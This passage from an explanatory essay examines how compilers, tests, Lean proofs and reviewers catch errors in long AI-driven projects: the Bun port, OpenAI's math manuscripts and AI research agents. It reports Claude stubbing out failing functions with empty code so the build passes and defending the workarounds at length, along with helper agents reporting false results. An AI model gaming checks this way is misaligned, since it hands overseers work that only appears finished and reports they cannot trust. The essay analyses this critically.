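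The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, roughly one for every 60 lines of the finished port. Sumner's system sorted them by the part of the program they were in, and the copies fixed them in the same groups of four. Once Bun could start, the copies moved on to its existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing about 1.4 million assertions, each a single condition that must hold. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port into the main version of Bun after every test had passed on six platforms and he had made sure none were skipped.

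The reviewers found faults that the compiler could not detect. In one case, new code that compiled without errors passed a piece of memory to another library to close, then released it before the library had finished. The library would have kept using the memory after its release, then released it a second time.

Sumner read much of the output, but when he found a problem he usually changed the instructions that had produced it instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, copies of Claude that shared a folder kept undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. When he asked for all the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing, and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and both habits stopped within hours.

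By 8 July, the team had fixed all 19 known cases of something that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Rust removes the kind of assertion Claude chose, including the code inside it, from the program that users receive. One such assertion contained the code that registered a file for reloading, so reloading broke for some users but still worked in the developers' test builds.

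Another fault arose because a temporary value was never replaced. A translator had set a storage block to 64 entries, where the original had 2,048, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. The smaller limit also exposed a counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. Comparing the port with the original could not have revealed this error, because both contained it.

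Nineteen faults in a million lines is about one per 53,000 lines. The comparison with one compiler error per 60 lines is rough, because a single slip can cause many compiler errors, but the difference is very large. Nineteen is a minimum, since the count ends before the first stable release. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives some outside confirmation that the port works. He found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This shows that many people were already running the new version, but not how often it failed.

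### Proofs that a program can check

A test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, whereas a *proof assistant* such as Lean checks every inference in a proof. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. A proof with 100,000 inferences is as reliable as one with ten, unless the kernel has a bug or somebody has added an extra axiom unnoticed.

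The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still unproved after almost three centuries. If someone writes "some even number" instead of "every even number", then 4 = 2 + 2 is a complete proof, and Lean will correctly accept it. Real mistakes are subtler. For instance, a definition may accidentally fit no object at all, which makes any theorem about such objects true because there are none to check.

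So a person still has to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses mean what was intended, but doesn't have to check this for the intermediate results. If an intermediate result means something other than its writer intended, either the conclusion still follows from it or a later step fails. The amount people must read therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof.

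In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and kept the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42% of the main results came with proofs written for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

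OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two depended on. A complete Lean proof of the same argument would have failed at that sign, before anything could build on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair a proof and others to clarify an assumption or correct a citation.

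The wrong sign was found after publication, but accounts differ on who found it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised in the first days are 2.4% of the total. That figure can't be used as an error rate, because experts can read only a few manuscripts at a time. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Seven of them seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, if he had been editing a journal,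 "it would have gone straight into the bin". Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean proof.

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct either. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the formal version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the kernel hasn't checked the written proof that readers have been trying to follow.

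A formal proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from, so a valid proof can be less original than its publisher claims. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August, each with a formal proof that anyone can rerun. OpenAI said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

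### Research that only experts could judge

In the third project, no compiler or proof-checking kernel could check the decisions that mattered most. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent. The papers' writers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the characters, or personas, that language models can take on, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model calls, and money for computing.

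On a scale from 1 to 6, the first paper got a 2 and the second a 1. Despite these low scores, the agents handled the engineering well, with almost no help. They rented machines, repaired them when they crashed, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. Five times a helper agent reported a false or misleading result, and each time the lead agent, which had instructions to check its helpers' work, caught it. In the second project, a repeat of the main experiment briefly seemed to overturn its finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake in them.

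The errors that survived were in the research design and the papers' conclusions. In the first project, the agent tested a handful of traits that it seemed to have picked by hand, using a measure that the project's grader considered potentially circular. In the second, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model. When they didn't work, it concluded that no such signal could work, which the project's grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

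The agents had already received much of this criticism. Each could send its draft to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. That reviewer never recommended acceptance. In the second project, it objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is close to Nguyen's point. But it listed such objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, which made the text more accurate but left the experiments just as weak.

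A failing test blocked the Bun port from being merged until someone dealt with the cause. By contrast, a bad review didn't stop the agent, which could add another caveat and carry on. Xie and colleagues similarly found that detecting planted false claims had almost no effect without a way to block them. But letting the AI reviewer block papers would be rash. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside review tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

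The most damaging mistakes came early. The first agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours because of experiments too small to be reliable, and did not change direction in the 110 hours it had left. Suppose only one of six ideas works, and a small experiment has a 40% chance of showing it. The agent will then discard the only good idea 60% of the time, and the paper will fail even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Later checks won't find the mistake, because dropping an idea doesn't produce an error message.

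Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Their system kept the agents from writing for the first 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough, so the safeguard depended on the kind of judgement the agents lacked.

At least one surviving error was easy to detect. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, but the conference allowed only nine and would have disqualified them without a review. The agents had been told the limit, and a few lines of code could have enforced it.

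A second attempt at the table question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar trouble, although this agent found a realistic dataset. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one. This evidence is thin because there were only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each grader had already answered the question in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

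### How a check resets the chain

In the Bun port, an error that the compiler or a test could detect lasted only until that check next ran. The copies then corrected it, and later work started from code that had passed. The wrong sign in the mathematics lasted long enough to spoil two more manuscripts. The agents' early decisions about research design were never reversed.

The effect on length is easy to calculate for an ideal check, one that finds every error and never rejects good work. Let e be the error rate per step, and let the check run after every m steps. If it finds an error, the model redoes those m steps. A stretch of m steps is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^m, so on average it takes 1/(1 − e)^m attempts, and a chain of n steps takes

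steps carried out = n / (1 − e)^m.

With a 1% error rate per step, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 0.004% chance of succeeding without a check. With the ideal check, the chain always succeeds eventually, and the interval between checks affects only how much work this takes.

| Steps between checks | Steps carried out to finish 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,106 |
| 100 | 2,732 |
| 1,000 (one check, at the end) | 23 million |

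Doubling the length of the chain only doubles the work if checks are frequent, but the work grows exponentially if the only check is at the end, as it did for votes on long answers in the Towers of Hanoi. Less work is needed when a check also locates the error, as a compiler does, because the model can then repair one line and leave the rest alone.

Real checks can't detect some kinds of error. Let u be the share of errors that a check misses. The check removes the rest, so the chain has an effective error rate of about u × e. If u is 5% in the example above, the 1,000-step chain is free of errors about 60% of the time, and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to about 1,370. Repeating the same check doesn't lower u, so catching the remaining errors takes a check that covers something new. In the Bun port, for example, reviewers found a memory fault in code that had compiled successfully.

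The value of u is also hard to know in advance, because a model that keeps working until a check passes may pass it without doing the job. The empty functions got past the compiler this way, and the added caveats nearly got past the reviewer. In the bicycle study, a program could confirm that every figure in a table appears in the article it came from, but it could not check whether marriage distances were the right thing to measure. Repeated passes would also give people less reason to question that choice.

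The three projects are not a controlled comparison. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and had a working program to copy. The research agents had far smaller budgets and nothing to copy, so their research might have failed even with better checks. Comparing the errors caught and missed within each project gives stronger evidence, because the model and the task stay the same. The research agents caught false results but not bad designs, and several of Bun's later faults appeared in conditions that its tests evidently had not covered.

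### What remains unproven for predictors

Developers trained all of these models well beyond pre-training, so none is a pure predictor, and the extra training may be why they kept working on a fault until it was gone. Nobody seems to have run a project of this size with a model that only predicts human text. Such a model might still be able to repair software, because its training text includes many forum posts in which programmers share error messages and the corrections that followed. But a record of failed attempts could make a faithful predictor more careless, as in the example of the clerk's ledger, so it would be better to give it only the latest code and the current error message.

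The compiler works the same way whoever wrote the code, so the arithmetic above would hold for a predictor with the same error rate and the same ability to make repairs, but nobody has measured either.

Outside checks also don't keep the predicted author human, since a prompt can be improbable even if every result in it is correct. The Bun port comes closest to a chain of human-level steps, because a competent programmer could have translated any one of the files. Experts had tried and failed for decades to get the results claimed in many of the mathematical manuscripts, so a predictor generating one of those would be more likely to predict a machine author.
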